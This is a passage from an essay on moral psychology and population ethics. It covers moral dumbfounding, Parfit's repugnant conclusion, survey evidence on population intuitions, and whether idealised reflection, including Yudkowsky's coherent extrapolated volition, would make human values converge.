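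On both accounts, resistance is some evidence of a value, because readers are applying their own moral standards to an imaginary world. But it may not show how firmly they hold that value. Shen-yi Liao, Nina Strohminger and Chandra Sripada (2014) found that readers more easily accepted that a normally immoral act was right within a story when the story was an Aztec myth than when it was a police drama. The readers' values are unlikely to have changed between genres, so the difference probably came from what they thought they were supposed to accept in each kind of story.

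### A value that someone cannot put into words

Suppose Helen condemns Julie and Mark, can't say why, and won't change her mind. She may hold a value she has never had to describe, just as speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state. In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser asked people to justify differences between their judgements of similar cases. Most could explain why they judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, but only about a third could adequately explain why they judged harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect.

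Helen may, for example, value a bond between siblings in which sex is out of the question. If so, the assurances about contraception and secrecy don't address her objection, which is to the act itself. Cushman argues in *Rationalization is rational* that inventing reasons after acting can be useful, because it is a way for people to work out the principles behind their automatic responses. A reason that Helen finds only afterwards could therefore be the right one.

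When we infer a value from a verdict, we should test it on new cases. If Helen cares about the bond between siblings, she should also object to sex between adopted siblings who grew up together, and object less if two biological siblings first met as adults. If her real concern is inbreeding, she should object more to the biological siblings than to the adopted ones.

### A rule for people who make mistakes

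Helen may instead follow a rule that does more good than judging each case separately. The philosopher R. M. Hare developed this idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple learned principles, such as "don't kill" and "keep your promises". At the critical level, they use full information and impartial reasoning to decide what would be best for everyone, including which principles people should learn. Hare thought we should mostly rely on the intuitive level, because we are often ignorant, rushed and biased in our own favour.

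Suppose surgeons sometimes believe that killing one patient would save five others, and that they are right in a proportion *r* of these cases. Each killing then saves 5*r* lives on average and ends one, so killing whenever they believe this saves lives overall only if *r* is more than 0.2. If each killing also frightens other patients away from hospitals, and two of them die as a result, *r* has to be more than 0.6. A rule against such killings would then save lives even if surgeons were right half the time.

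Hare's theory explains why people keep refusing when a story stipulates that an exception would work. Someone who has learned the rule well should find breaking it repugnant, and people who drop it whenever an argument seems good enough lose the protection it provides. Royzman and colleagues found some support for this account. They asked students why they considered it *inherently* wrong to break a moral norm, and about 71 per cent appealed to bad consequences for people in general.

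Bernard Williams objected that people can't easily regard their deepest commitments as useful devices and still feel committed to them. This is a serious problem for someone who tries to think at both levels at once, but many people never ask what their rules are for. Helen may treat the incest taboo as a reason in itself, which makes it a value in the ordinary sense. But it isn't one of her core values if she would give it up on learning that it did no good.

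### An emotion that misfires

Björklund and colleagues also dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and asked students to drink the juice. They treated further refusals as another example of people being unable to justify themselves. Royzman and colleagues reply that the unpleasantness of drinking the juice is a perfectly good reason to refuse. But that reason would not justify condemning someone else for drinking it, and Helen is condemning other people.

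Some emotional reactions occur even when people know there is no danger. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman and colleagues had people perform pretend acts of violence, such as hitting a realistic baby doll against a table. The participants knew nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels still constricted, which is a sign of stress.

Evidence also suggests that people's judgements about incest partly depend on an irrelevant cue. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2003) found that people who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex while growing up objected more strongly to incest between *other* siblings. This was true even if they weren't genetically related to the sibling they grew up with. The researchers think the mind uses years of living together as a sign of kinship. Helen would probably agree that her childhood living arrangements have no bearing on whether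 Julie and Mark did wrong.

The evidence on disgust is mixed. Royzman's students were more likely to condemn the siblings if they felt disgusted, but disgust no longer reliably predicted their verdicts once the researchers controlled for whether the students thought the relationship would suffer. In the study by Stanley and colleagues, judgements about the cousins correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80) than with the perceived risk of harm (0.61). But people may feel disgusted *because* they think an act is wrong. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined the results of experiments that induced disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, and found that this disgust made moral judgements only slightly harsher. The effect disappeared when they corrected for unpublished studies.

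Helen's disgust is a false alarm if she cares only about harm and really believes there was none. But if she cares about the bond between siblings, her disgust is an accurate response to something she values.

### A signal of trustworthiness

People may also refuse because others trust those who do. *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett, 2016) reports five studies in which participants learned how other people had answered sacrificial dilemmas. Participants generally considered those who rejected sacrifice more moral and trustworthy, and preferred them as partners. They also entrusted them with more money in a game in which the partner could keep it all. This makes sense, because someone who accepts such sacrifices might also sacrifice a friend for a good enough cause.

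Everett and colleagues found the same preference in 2018 in four further studies with 2,086 participants. Awad and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had shown the effect only in Western societies. In 2021, Everett and others published a study in which about 24,000 people in 22 countries judged leaders facing COVID-19 dilemmas. Participants had less trust in leaders who would sacrifice some people for the greater good, but more trust in leaders who wanted to help people everywhere equally. So people don't distrust every view that gives weight to overall welfare.

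These studies show that refusing can improve a person's reputation, but not that people refuse for that reason. Sarah Rom and Paul Conway (2018) provide more direct evidence that people can use their answers to shape how others see them. Participants rejected sacrifice more when trying to seem warm than when trying to seem competent.

### Can a signal express a real value?

A refusal that serves as a signal may not express what a person values. If someone privately thinks pushing is right but says the opposite to impress a date, her answer shows only that she wants the date to like her.

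According to most signalling explanations, evolution or upbringing has given people a sincere rather than feigned aversion to sacrificing others, because people with that aversion gained more friends and allies. Parents probably love their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants, but the parents' love is still real. In the same way, Helen can care about not using people as means even if such concern became common because it made people look trustworthy.

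A signal also usually has to be accurate for people to keep trusting it. If people who refused to push were no less likely than others to betray a friend, observers would eventually have good reason to ignore the refusal. The easiest way to convince others for years that you won't sacrifice them may be to become someone who won't. But Everett's experiments show that people trust refusers without showing that the trust is deserved. Observers could be wrong, and people would still benefit from refusing.

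The origin of a value can affect whether people keep it on reflection. If Helen discovers that she adopted a view only because her friends admired it, she may decide that she never had a good reason for it. But a parent who reads about how parental love evolved is unlikely to stop loving her children. A refusal that originated in signalling can therefore still express a value, but its origin gives us a reason to check whether the value would survive reflection. It also casts some doubt on whether others share the value, since different groups may admire different answers.

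### Telling the explanations apart

Asking Helen for a reason does little to separate the four explanations, since she might be unable to give one under any of them. Defeating her arguments doesn't help much either, because people with a good rule or an unspoken value may be as stubborn as people driven by emotion. Measuring her disgust has the same problem, since values cause emotions. Comparisons between countries are also weak evidence for signalling. Awad and colleagues found that people accept sacrifice more where they can easily change friends, but they acknowledge that competition for new friends could have produced the opposite result.

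Other tests give the explanations a better chance to fail.

| Test | Unspoken value | Useful rule | Misfiring emotion | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe an act of the same kind in a way that arouses little emotion | She still objects | She still objects | She objects less | She still objects if others would |
| Guarantee that there is no risk of error or of setting a bad example | She still objects | She admits that this act is right, but may still feel reluctant | She still objects | She still objects if others would |
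| Give her an audience that admires the opposite answer | No change | No change | No change | She changes her answer if she was trying to impress |
| Tell her the suspected cause and ask if she wants to keep the reaction | She keeps it | She keeps it as a safeguard | She would rather lose it | She may keep it if she cares about more than admiration |

A guarantee works only if Helen believes it, so researchers should ask her what she thinks the risks are. They should also rule out both risk beforehand and harm afterwards. Otherwise, she can still condemn Julie and Mark for taking a risk, as she would condemn a drunk driver who happened to hurt no one.

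Observing people in private can reveal deliberate signalling, but not a signalling habit they learned in public. Jillian Jordan and David Rand (2020) found that people in anonymous experiments expressed less outrage at a selfish stranger if they had a chance to show their own generosity by sharing money. They seemed to be managing their reputation even though nobody could identify them.

The most direct way to find out whether Helen endorses her reaction is to ask whether she wants to keep it. Someone with a fear of flying would usually be glad to lose it, whereas someone who can't bear cruelty would not. But Helen may say she wants to keep her reaction because that answer makes her look trustworthy. She would give stronger evidence by sticking to it in private when doing so left her worse off.

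## Can common judgements about extreme cases all be true together?

Someone can stand by each of her moral judgements and still find that they contradict one another. The clearest examples come from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that a few seemingly obvious judgements lead, step by step, to one that most philosophers find unacceptable.

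### The mere addition argument

Suppose a number measures how well each person's life goes. Zero is neutral, any life above zero is worth living, and 100 is superb. Here are three possible populations, alike in every other respect.

| | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 10 | 1,100 billion | 55 |
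| B | 20 billion at 60 | 1,200 billion | 60 |

A+ is A with another 10 billion people, who live so far away that the two groups never meet. The extra people have lives worth living, and nobody is worse off because they exist, so their existence does not seem to make the outcome worse. B has as many people as A+, with higher total and average wellbeing and perfect equality, so B seems better than A+. But if A+ is no worse than A, and B is better than A+, then B should be better than A.

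We can repeat the two steps. If we add 20 billion people at level 1 to B, the average falls to 30.5. A population of 40 billion people all at level 31 is better than this one, because it has a higher total, a higher average and more equality. If we keep doubling the population with people at level 1 and then levelling everyone to just above the average, we get 80 billion people at 17, 160 billion at 10, 320 billion at 6, 640 billion at 4, and finally 1.28 trillion at 3. The argument implies that this last population is better than A, although its members' lives are barely worth living.

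Parfit called this result the repugnant conclusion. It says that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, there is some much larger imaginable population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, presents the problem as a conflict between four claims:

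- Adding people with lives worth living does not make an outcome worse.
- If two populations are the same size, the one with a higher average and more equality is better.
- "Better than" is transitive, which means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.
- The repugnant conclusion is false.

Parfit noticed a gap in the first step. A+ might be neither better than A, nor worse, nor equally good, because there might be no way to rank them. B could then be better than A+ without being better than A. Similarly, a person may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music. A slightly higher salary would make the legal career better, but she may still be unable to rank it against music.

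Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, closes this gap by making the first step benefit everyone. He starts with 1 million people at a welfare level of 100. In his version of A+, the same people are at 101 and another 99 million are at 1. The original people gain, and the new ones would rather have their lives than not exist. In Z, the final population, all 100 million people are at 3. Z has a higher total than A+ (300 million against 200 million), a higher average and perfect equality. If both steps are improvements, Z is better than the population he started with.

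### An impossibility theorem

Rejecting one of Rocché's four claims would not end the trouble. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) that no ranking of populations by their members' welfare can meet all of these conditions:

1. If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
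2. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
3. There is some number of people with excellent lives such that adding them, along with one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing, is at least as good as adding the same number of people with lives barely worth living.
4. The repugnant conclusion is false.
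5. If the existing people are unaffected, it is never better to add people with lives not worth living than to add people with lives worth living.
6. An equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

These conditions conflict roughly as follows. Suppose Z is not better than A, as the fourth condition allows. By the sixth condition, Z is at least as good as A plus a great many people with even poorer lives, so adding those people does not improve A and may well make it worse. But if adding a huge number of people whose lives are just worth living is bad, adding one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing seems less bad, and the fifth condition rules out preferring the second option.

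Ranking populations by average welfare avoids the repugnant conclusion, because A has a far higher average than Z. But suppose we must add either 10 billion people at 10 or one tortured person at −100 to A. Adding the tortured person ranks as better, because it barely changes the average, while adding the 10 billion reduces it to 55. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes, philosophers have found it surprisingly difficult to avoid the conclusion without accepting something equally counterintuitive.

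### Do people accept the steps?

These conflicts threaten the coherence of people's values only if people make the judgements involved. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, all recruited in the United States.

One experiment tested the first step of Parfit's argument. Participants compared a population of 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 with a population of the same people plus 1,000 less happy people. They were told that the two groups in the larger population would never meet. In the table, 1 means the smaller population is much better, 4 means both are equally good, and 7 means the larger is much better.

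| Welfare of the extra people | Average rating when asked for a gut reaction | Average rating when asked to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| 90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |

On average, participants thought the outcome was worse if the extra people at 10 existed, even though they had all accepted that such lives are worth living. Many people would reject the first step of Parfit's argument.

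But when asked a general question, the same participants tended to say that it is good for new happy people to come into existence, even if they are less happy than the current average (4.85, where 4 means neither good nor bad). Twenty-seven per cent called such additions good in general but favoured the smaller population in the examples. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people think about the new lives when answering the general question, but judge each population as a whole in the examples.

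The conflict was stronger with miserable populations. Participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first 1,000. The second group raises the average slightly, but it adds 1,000 lives of nearly the worst suffering imaginable. When asked the general question, participants said it was bad for such people to come into existence, and 35 per cent contradicted themselves.

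Another experiment came closer to the repugnant conclusion, using a happiness scale on which 0 was neutral and 100 was perfect bliss. Participants preferred 100,000 people at 90 to 1,000 people at 100, and were about evenly balanced when the larger population was at 70. When it was at 50, they preferred the 1,000 people, even to a billion people at 50. Reflection made them more favourable to the larger population, but not enough to reverse this last preference. Lives at 50 are still much better than the ones in Parfit's example.

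In two other experiments, participants thought a world became better when it gained one very happy person, whether it had been empty or already held 10 billion people at a neutral level of happiness. This is evidence against the philosopher Jan Narveson's claim that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". People seem to care about both total and average happiness, and to give the average more weight when the two conflict.

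Some participants struggled with the questions. In one experiment, only 47 per cent recognised that 4,000 people at 60 have the same total happiness as 6,000 people at 40. In the experiment with a billion people, 96 of the 622 recruits thought that someone at the neutral point would be extremely unhappy. Caviola and colleagues found the same patterns with and without the people who made such mistakes, so confusion about the scale doesn't explain the patterns.

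The Unjournal commissioned two public evaluations of this study. Reinstein, summarising them, called the work a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be confident about the public's intuitions. The study also sampled only Americans, so it cannot show whether these judgements are shared across societies.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Huemer thinks we should accept the conclusion because the judgements that lead to it are more trustworthy than the one against it. He suggests that when we compare A with Z, we imagine living in each and prefer A because we would be happier there. That preference ignores the people who exist only in Z. He also follows the philosopher John Broome in warning that we cannot picture very large numbers. A billion lives and a trillion feel much the same to us, so we may underestimate how much welfare Z contains.

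The survey gives these explanations mixed support. Trouble with huge numbers cannot explain why participants preferred 1,000 people at 100 to 100,000 at 50, since both populations would fit in a city. Huemer's argument doesn't depend on huge numbers either, because we can divide his figures by a million and compare one person at 100 with 100 people at 3. The idea that people imagine themselves in each population better explains the preference for the 1,000, but someone who did only that would also choose 1,000 people at 100 over 100,000 at 90, and participants didn't.

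We may also misjudge what a life at 3 is like. Such a life must contain more good than bad, and some philosophers suspect that many ordinary lives are not much better. If we picture constant hunger or loneliness, we may be imagining a life below zero, and a trillion of those would be terrible.

Parfit became less sure of his earlier reasoning. In 2017 he wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss strong arguments just because he found their conclusions hard to believe. Avoiding that mistake is a fair rule when we are looking for the correct theory. But it does not settle what people value, because someone who follows the argument may either accept its conclusion or become less confident in its premises.

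### Rejecting a step

The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists many ways to block the argument. Averaging welfare blocks it at the first step but, as we saw, can favour adding a tortured person. Narveson's neutrality about creating people also casts doubt on the first step in Parfit's version, because it gives us no reason to welcome the extra lives. Neutrality doesn't help against Huemer's version, because the people who exist in both outcomes are better off in A+.

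Another option is to say that no number of lives barely worth living could be worth as much as a population of excellent lives. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1996 that any such limit has a drawback, and an essay called *The train to crazy town* explains his argument in non-technical terms. Suppose outcome A is better than outcome B in every respect except the amount of welfare, and we keep adding happy lives to B. The additions must eventually outweigh everything else unless the value of each further one shrinks rapidly towards zero.

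For example, suppose A's advantages are worth 100 points and we add happy people to B in equal batches. If each batch is worth 1 point, B overtakes A at the 101st. If the first batch is worth 1 point and each later batch is worth half the one before, the total stays below 2 points and B never catches up. But the thirtieth batch is then worth less than a five-hundred-millionth of the first, even though its members are just as happy.

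Caviola's participants showed a milder version of this pattern. They preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 people to one of 1,000, but preferred 1 billion to 10 billion, even though they were told to assume there would be no overcrowding or shortage of resources. Some of their comments suggest they worried about overcrowding anyway.

Cowen's argument assumes that we can rank every pair of options. The essay suggests dropping this assumption and accepting, as Isaiah Berlin did, that some values have no common measure. We could then compare outcomes when the difference is clear and accept that others can't be ranked. This is a reasonable view of ethics, but it doesn't by itself answer Huemer. If both of his steps are improvements and "better than" is transitive, then Z is better than A. Someone who accepts transitivity but says that A and Z can't be ranked therefore has to reject one of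 the steps as well.

### Giving up transitivity

The philosopher Larry Temkin argued in 1987 that "better than" may not be transitive, because different considerations may matter in different comparisons. When we compare A+ with A, it matters that the extra people harm nobody. When we compare B with A+, equality matters. When we compare B with A, it matters how much worse off people are in B. On this view, all three judgements might be correct even though we cannot rank the populations from best to worst.

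Huemer replies that someone with circular preferences would pay to end up where she started. Suppose she prefers A+ to A, B to A+, and A to B. Starting with A, she would pay a little to exchange it for A+, a little more to exchange A+ for B, and a little more to get back to A.

Temkin could say that it is not always rational to pay for whatever is better. Huemer has a second argument that doesn't depend on what anyone would pay, and we can adapt it to these three populations. Imagine two universes, each with three regions that never affect one another. The first has A, B and A+ in its three regions, and the second has B, A+ and A. The first universe is better in every region, since A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is better than A. But both universes contain exactly the same populations in a different order, so it is hard to believe that either is better.

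A defender of Temkin can reject the region-by-region comparison, because Temkin thinks that how good A is depends on what we compare it with. That reply is consistent, but anyone who accepts it gives up a single ranking and would also fail the test for contradictions that most participants in the war experiment passed.

### Is avoiding the conclusion a test of a theory?

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues argue that population ethics has given the repugnant conclusion too much attention. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that the theory's other properties also matter and may be decisive. They do not agree on whether the conclusion is true.

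They also make these claims for different reasons. Some distrust the intuition, and some think the impossibility theorems are good arguments for the conclusion. Others note that nobody may ever be able to create such a vast population, so a theory could imply the conclusion and still be an acceptable guide to every choice we actually face. Still others doubt that "a life barely worth living" has a clear meaning out of context.

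Zuber and colleagues add that the paradox gives no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They may be right, but their claim is about ethics, not human psychology. A correct ranking of all populations could exist even if most people's judgements contradicted it.

### Standards that agree until the extremes

The paradox may arise because people learned their values from cases in which different standards gave the same answer. Alexander (2018) begins *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* by noting that even when two qualities are strongly correlated, the same person rarely has the most of both. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm may not have the strongest grip. We can call someone "strong" without specifying arm or grip strength until we have to decide which of two very strong people is stronger.

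Happiness works similarly. According to Alexander, Scandinavian countries rank first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from worst to best possible, but Latin American countries rank first when they ask how much positive emotion people feel. He imagines two people, Mr Red and Ms Green, who learned the word "happiness" from the same kinds of examples, such as a contented millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These examples don't show whether life satisfaction or positive emotion matters more, and the two end up with slightly different concepts.

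Mr Red and Ms Green both think Costa Rica is obviously happier than North Korea. But Mr Red's scale gives Finland 5 and Costa Rica 4, while Ms Green's gives Finland 4.5 and Costa Rica 5. They might agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness and never notice the difference. Similarly, Ann and Carla agreed about every standard trolley case and differed only over Shove Aside.

Alexander thinks that moral theories agree in the same way. A utilitarian, a religious believer and someone who follows strict moral rules all condemn stealing from the poor, but they would remake the universe very differently if they could. He compares them to train lines that share a stretch of track before heading for opposite ends of the map. Moral theories diverge more than the measures in the example of strength, since a person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, whereas one moral theory's ideal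 world may horrify someone who holds another.

The same split can occur within one person. Alexander says he intuitively feels he should follow all the lines at once, so every destination beyond the shared track seems wrong to him.

Total and average welfare fit his account exactly. As long as the number of people is fixed, the total is the average multiplied by a constant, so anything that raises one raises the other. A child who learns from such cases that it is good to make people better off cannot tell which of the two she has learned to care about. The two standards can rank outcomes differently only when the number of people changes. Alexander similarly says that utilitarianism works well as long as creating and destroying people is hard.

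### Similar brains and compromise

Those who expect less divergence can reply that some correlations hold even at the extremes. Human brains are very similar, so people may extend their values to new cases in similar ways. Modern life is already far removed from the conditions in which humans evolved, yet people have come to agree on some important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong. When people disagree, they can bargain. Many disagreements are also about how people want to live their own lives, and if there is enough room, someone who wants solitude and someone who wants constant company can both get their way.

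This reply is right that a small difference between two people's concepts need not grow into a disagreement about everything. But people with similar brains can still weigh values differently, and a difference too small to notice in ordinary cases may lead them to disagree about an extreme one. It is also unclear whether agreement about slavery is a relevant precedent. Slavery harms people who already exist, so total welfare, average welfare and most ideas about rights all count against it.

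Compromise helps with only some conflicts. If one group wants to fill a region of space with A and another wants to fill it with Z, they could divide the region. That would not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to create any lives as poor as those in Z. Compromise also doesn't help someone who is drawn to both standards, because she must still decide how much weight to give each. Even a successful bargain shows that people can live with each other's values, but not that they share them.

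### Incoherent, mistaken or unsettled?

Anyone who firmly accepts all four of Rocché's claims has incoherent values, but it is less clear that many people do. Caviola's participants tended to reject the first claim in concrete cases and accept it when it was stated in general terms. The researchers did not ask the same people to compare A with A+, A+ with B, and A with Z, so we can't tell how many would contradict themselves across the whole argument.

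Some of the judgements are probably mistakes by people's own standards. The best example is the preference for adding 1,000 people in agony because they suffer slightly less than the people who already exist. Participants condemned such additions when considering them in general terms, and few would defend them for improving the average.

The preference for 1,000 very happy people over a much larger and less happy population is harder to dismiss. Reflection weakened it only modestly, and people who care about how good lives are at their best have a reason for it that doesn't depend on a mistake. I would not call this preference irrational merely because it conflicts with adding up welfare, since that would assume that adding up welfare is the right way to compare populations.

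The most plausible explanation for much of the conflict is that people care about both total and average welfare but have never settled how to trade one against the other. That would explain why their answers depended on whether a question drew attention to the added lives or to the whole population. Machery's doubts about unusual cases would also apply here, because people have learned from familiar choices to care about welfare but not how to compare populations of different sizes.

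If this explanation were right and people had no settled answer, we might expect them to say so. In the one experiment that let participants answer that a question made no sense or that they didn't know, fewer than 2 per cent did. However, that experiment asked about adding a single person, which is an easier question than comparing A with Z. People also often answer confidently and change their minds a week later, as they do about sacrificial dilemmas.

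Researchers could test this better by taking the same people through Parfit's whole argument, asking how sure they were of each judgement, pointing out any contradiction and asking again a month later. People who still firmly held all the conflicting judgements would have incoherent values. If most people gave up the same judgement and did not return to it, that judgement was probably a mistake. If they gave up different judgements depending on which comparison they saw first, their values would not settle the question.

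Although values of this kind are unsettled, humans could still share a coherent core that covers choices where the number of people is fixed. But people already face some choices that affect how many people will exist. A couple deciding whether to have a child, or a government deciding how much to spend on preventing human extinction, has to decide how much it matters that more people get to live.

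## Would people's values converge if they knew more and reflected longer?

A couple who can't decide how much it matters to bring a new person into the world might settle the question by learning more and thinking longer, but it is less clear that another couple would reach the same answer. The convergence thesis says that people's values would converge if everyone knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. If it is true, humans might share a core of values that surveys can't detect because nobody has reflected enough yet.

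Versions of the thesis differ over who would agree. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that every fully rational being would agree about what there is reason to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, hoped only that humans would agree about enough to guide a very powerful machine.

### What fully rational people would want

Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) starts from the idea that you have a reason to do something if you would want yourself to do it after faultless deliberation. Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) explains that this takes a fully rational person, one who has no false beliefs and knows every relevant fact. She also imagines her options properly, makes no mistakes about how to achieve her ends, and cares whether her desires are coherent and justified. These conditions don't include kindness or fairness, so it would be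 a real discovery if everyone who met them wanted the same things.

Smith claimed that reasons exist only if fully rational people would converge in their desires, and that we can be fairly confident they would. He argued that without convergence, a person's reasons would depend on the desires she happened to start with, which would make them too arbitrary to have authority. He expected convergence because moral argument tends to produce agreement and has already settled some disputes that once looked hopeless.

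People whose values converged could still have different tastes. Smith prefers beer, but he can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a bar that serves good wine. Sobel replies that fully rational people would also have to agree about which preferences are only tastes. He borrows an example from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. Gibbard's opposition to cruelty is different, because he wants not to be cruel even if he someday comes to want to be. Some people treat dressing fashionably as a taste and others treat it as an ideal, and perfect reasoning would have to resolve that disagreement as well as the moral ones.

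Sobel doubts that people's values would converge, and he denies that reasons depend on convergence. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla has a reason to choose chocolate, whatever other people would want. On his reading of Smith, if people's values didn't converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* adds that Smith's condition requires unanimity, so a single fully rational dissenter would be enough to make it fail. One example is Gilbert Harman's successful criminal, who sees no reason to stop harming others.

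Smith now thinks his argument for convergence failed. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon, after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds to reject them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, and Shcanlon concludes that morality consists of principles nobody could reasonably reject. If one of them has reasoned badly, we need to say which. We can't just pick the one with the false moral theory, because Smith was using convergence to establish that there are moral truths.

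Smith now offers a different argument, based on what it takes to be a good agent. Agents act on their beliefs about how to get what they want, and some do so more successfully than others. An ideal agent would reliably do what it has most reason to do in any circumstances. But its success is fragile if its own later desires or other agents might get in the way. He concludes that ideal agents must want everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere when others do so.

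This argument would establish less agreement than the old one, because ideal agents could share these two desires and still differ in many others. One step is also doubtful, since a powerful thief who interferes with others may still succeed for years because they leave him alone. Smith can answer that the thief's success is fragile, because he might have met someone stronger. That fragility gives the thief a reason to want others not to interfere with him, but it is much less clear why it gives him a reason not to interfere with them.

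### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered what goal to give an AI far more powerful than any human. He did not trust programmers to write down the right moral principles, so he proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would then act on the wishes that converged.

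In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. In a harder case, which involves more than missing facts, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says that Steve is a danger to others, but he is really acting out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder, because the person Fred wants to become would be horrified by it.

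Yudkowsky did not assume that people's extrapolated wishes would agree, and he insisted that the AI must not force them to. When it can't predict what people would decide, it should leave their options open and wait. When people's wishes conflict, it should consider how strong and clear they are as well as how many people have them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

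He also thought that preventing an outcome should take less agreement than bringing one about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That might justify stopping people from destroying all the cheesecake, but not making everyone eat it. Later in the text he made these rules about agreement optional, partly because they might make it too hard for people to replace a bad starting procedure.

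Yudkowsky says that if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. The programmers could then try a few other reasonable definitions of what humanity wants. If none produced a coherent answer, they would have to accept that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense.

Yudkowsky gave some reasons for optimism. Many disagreements rest on mistaken beliefs, which more knowledge would correct. Hostile wishes also tend to cancel out, because each side in a conflict wants the other to lose, while people who wish everyone well want the same thing. But he also saw a real possibility that 80 per cent of people would converge on a selfish outlook and vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. As a safeguard, he proposed a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted result and stop the process, but not change the result.

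### How a person can be wrong about her own values

In his 2008 essay *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky argues that people can be mistaken about their values even if those values come from their own minds. He compares a person's morality to a short computer program with a very long output. Someone can have the program without knowing everything it will print. On this view, a person makes a moral error when her current judgment differs from what her own standard implies.

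His example is Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong. Bob could be mistaken by his own lights in several ways:

- He might have false beliefs about what a fetus can experience.
- He might have defined "person" while confused about consciousness, and would define it differently if he understood consciousness better.
- His Christian upbringing might still affect how he weighs the arguments, although he now thinks it should not.
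- He might believe that God's word determines what is right, and might give up that belief if he knew more about the universe.

When Sally says abortion is permissible and Bob says it isn't, each assumes that most humans would come to share their view after hearing the right facts and arguments. If Sally and Bob have the same underlying standard, at least one of them is wrong about what it permits. If their standards differ, Yudkowsky says, they are wrong to think they disagree. They have different goals, like a machine that copies paperclips and one that copies pencils.

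The philosopher Richard Chappell objects, in a comment on the essay, that Bob and Sally could disagree even if no argument would move either of them. Most people would probably side with Chappell. A person who condemns torture doesn't usually mean that it is wrong only by a standard she shares with the torturer. Still, we can accept Yudkowsky's account of error without his account of disagreement, because Bob can be wrong about what his own values imply whether or not anyone else shares them.

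### Strange values without a mistake

Correcting people's errors might not end their disagreements about values. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) considers "ideally coherent eccentrics", people who have all the facts and make no error of logic but value strange things. One is a version of the emperor Caligula whose aim is to make others suffer. Another, whom Derek Parfit invented, cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Street thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values. If these characters really are coherent, then they have reason to act as they do, however much the rest of us object.

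Such people are hard to imagine in full. The man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays might book an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid mild pain on Wednesday. If his preferences change at midnight, he will regret the booking as soon as Tuesday comes. Chappell notes in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), as Street does, that the man's earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. He would resemble two people with opposite values more than one person with odd values.

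Caligula is more troubling because his outlook has no obvious internal conflicts. His case is enough to refute Smith's original thesis, because that thesis covered every possible rational being. But it doesn't show that real humans would diverge. If complex mental machinery is universal in our species, as the argument from adaptation suggests, few people should start out with an outlook close to his.

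People don't have to be eccentric to disagree, though. Knowing all the facts would not give someone who puts honesty before kindness a reason to reverse the order. Defenders of the convergence thesis need to explain why better reasoning would also bring people's rankings of values together.

### Which kind of reflection counts?

People can also improve their knowledge and reasoning in different ways, which may lead them to different values. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith argues that the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value has trouble with circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

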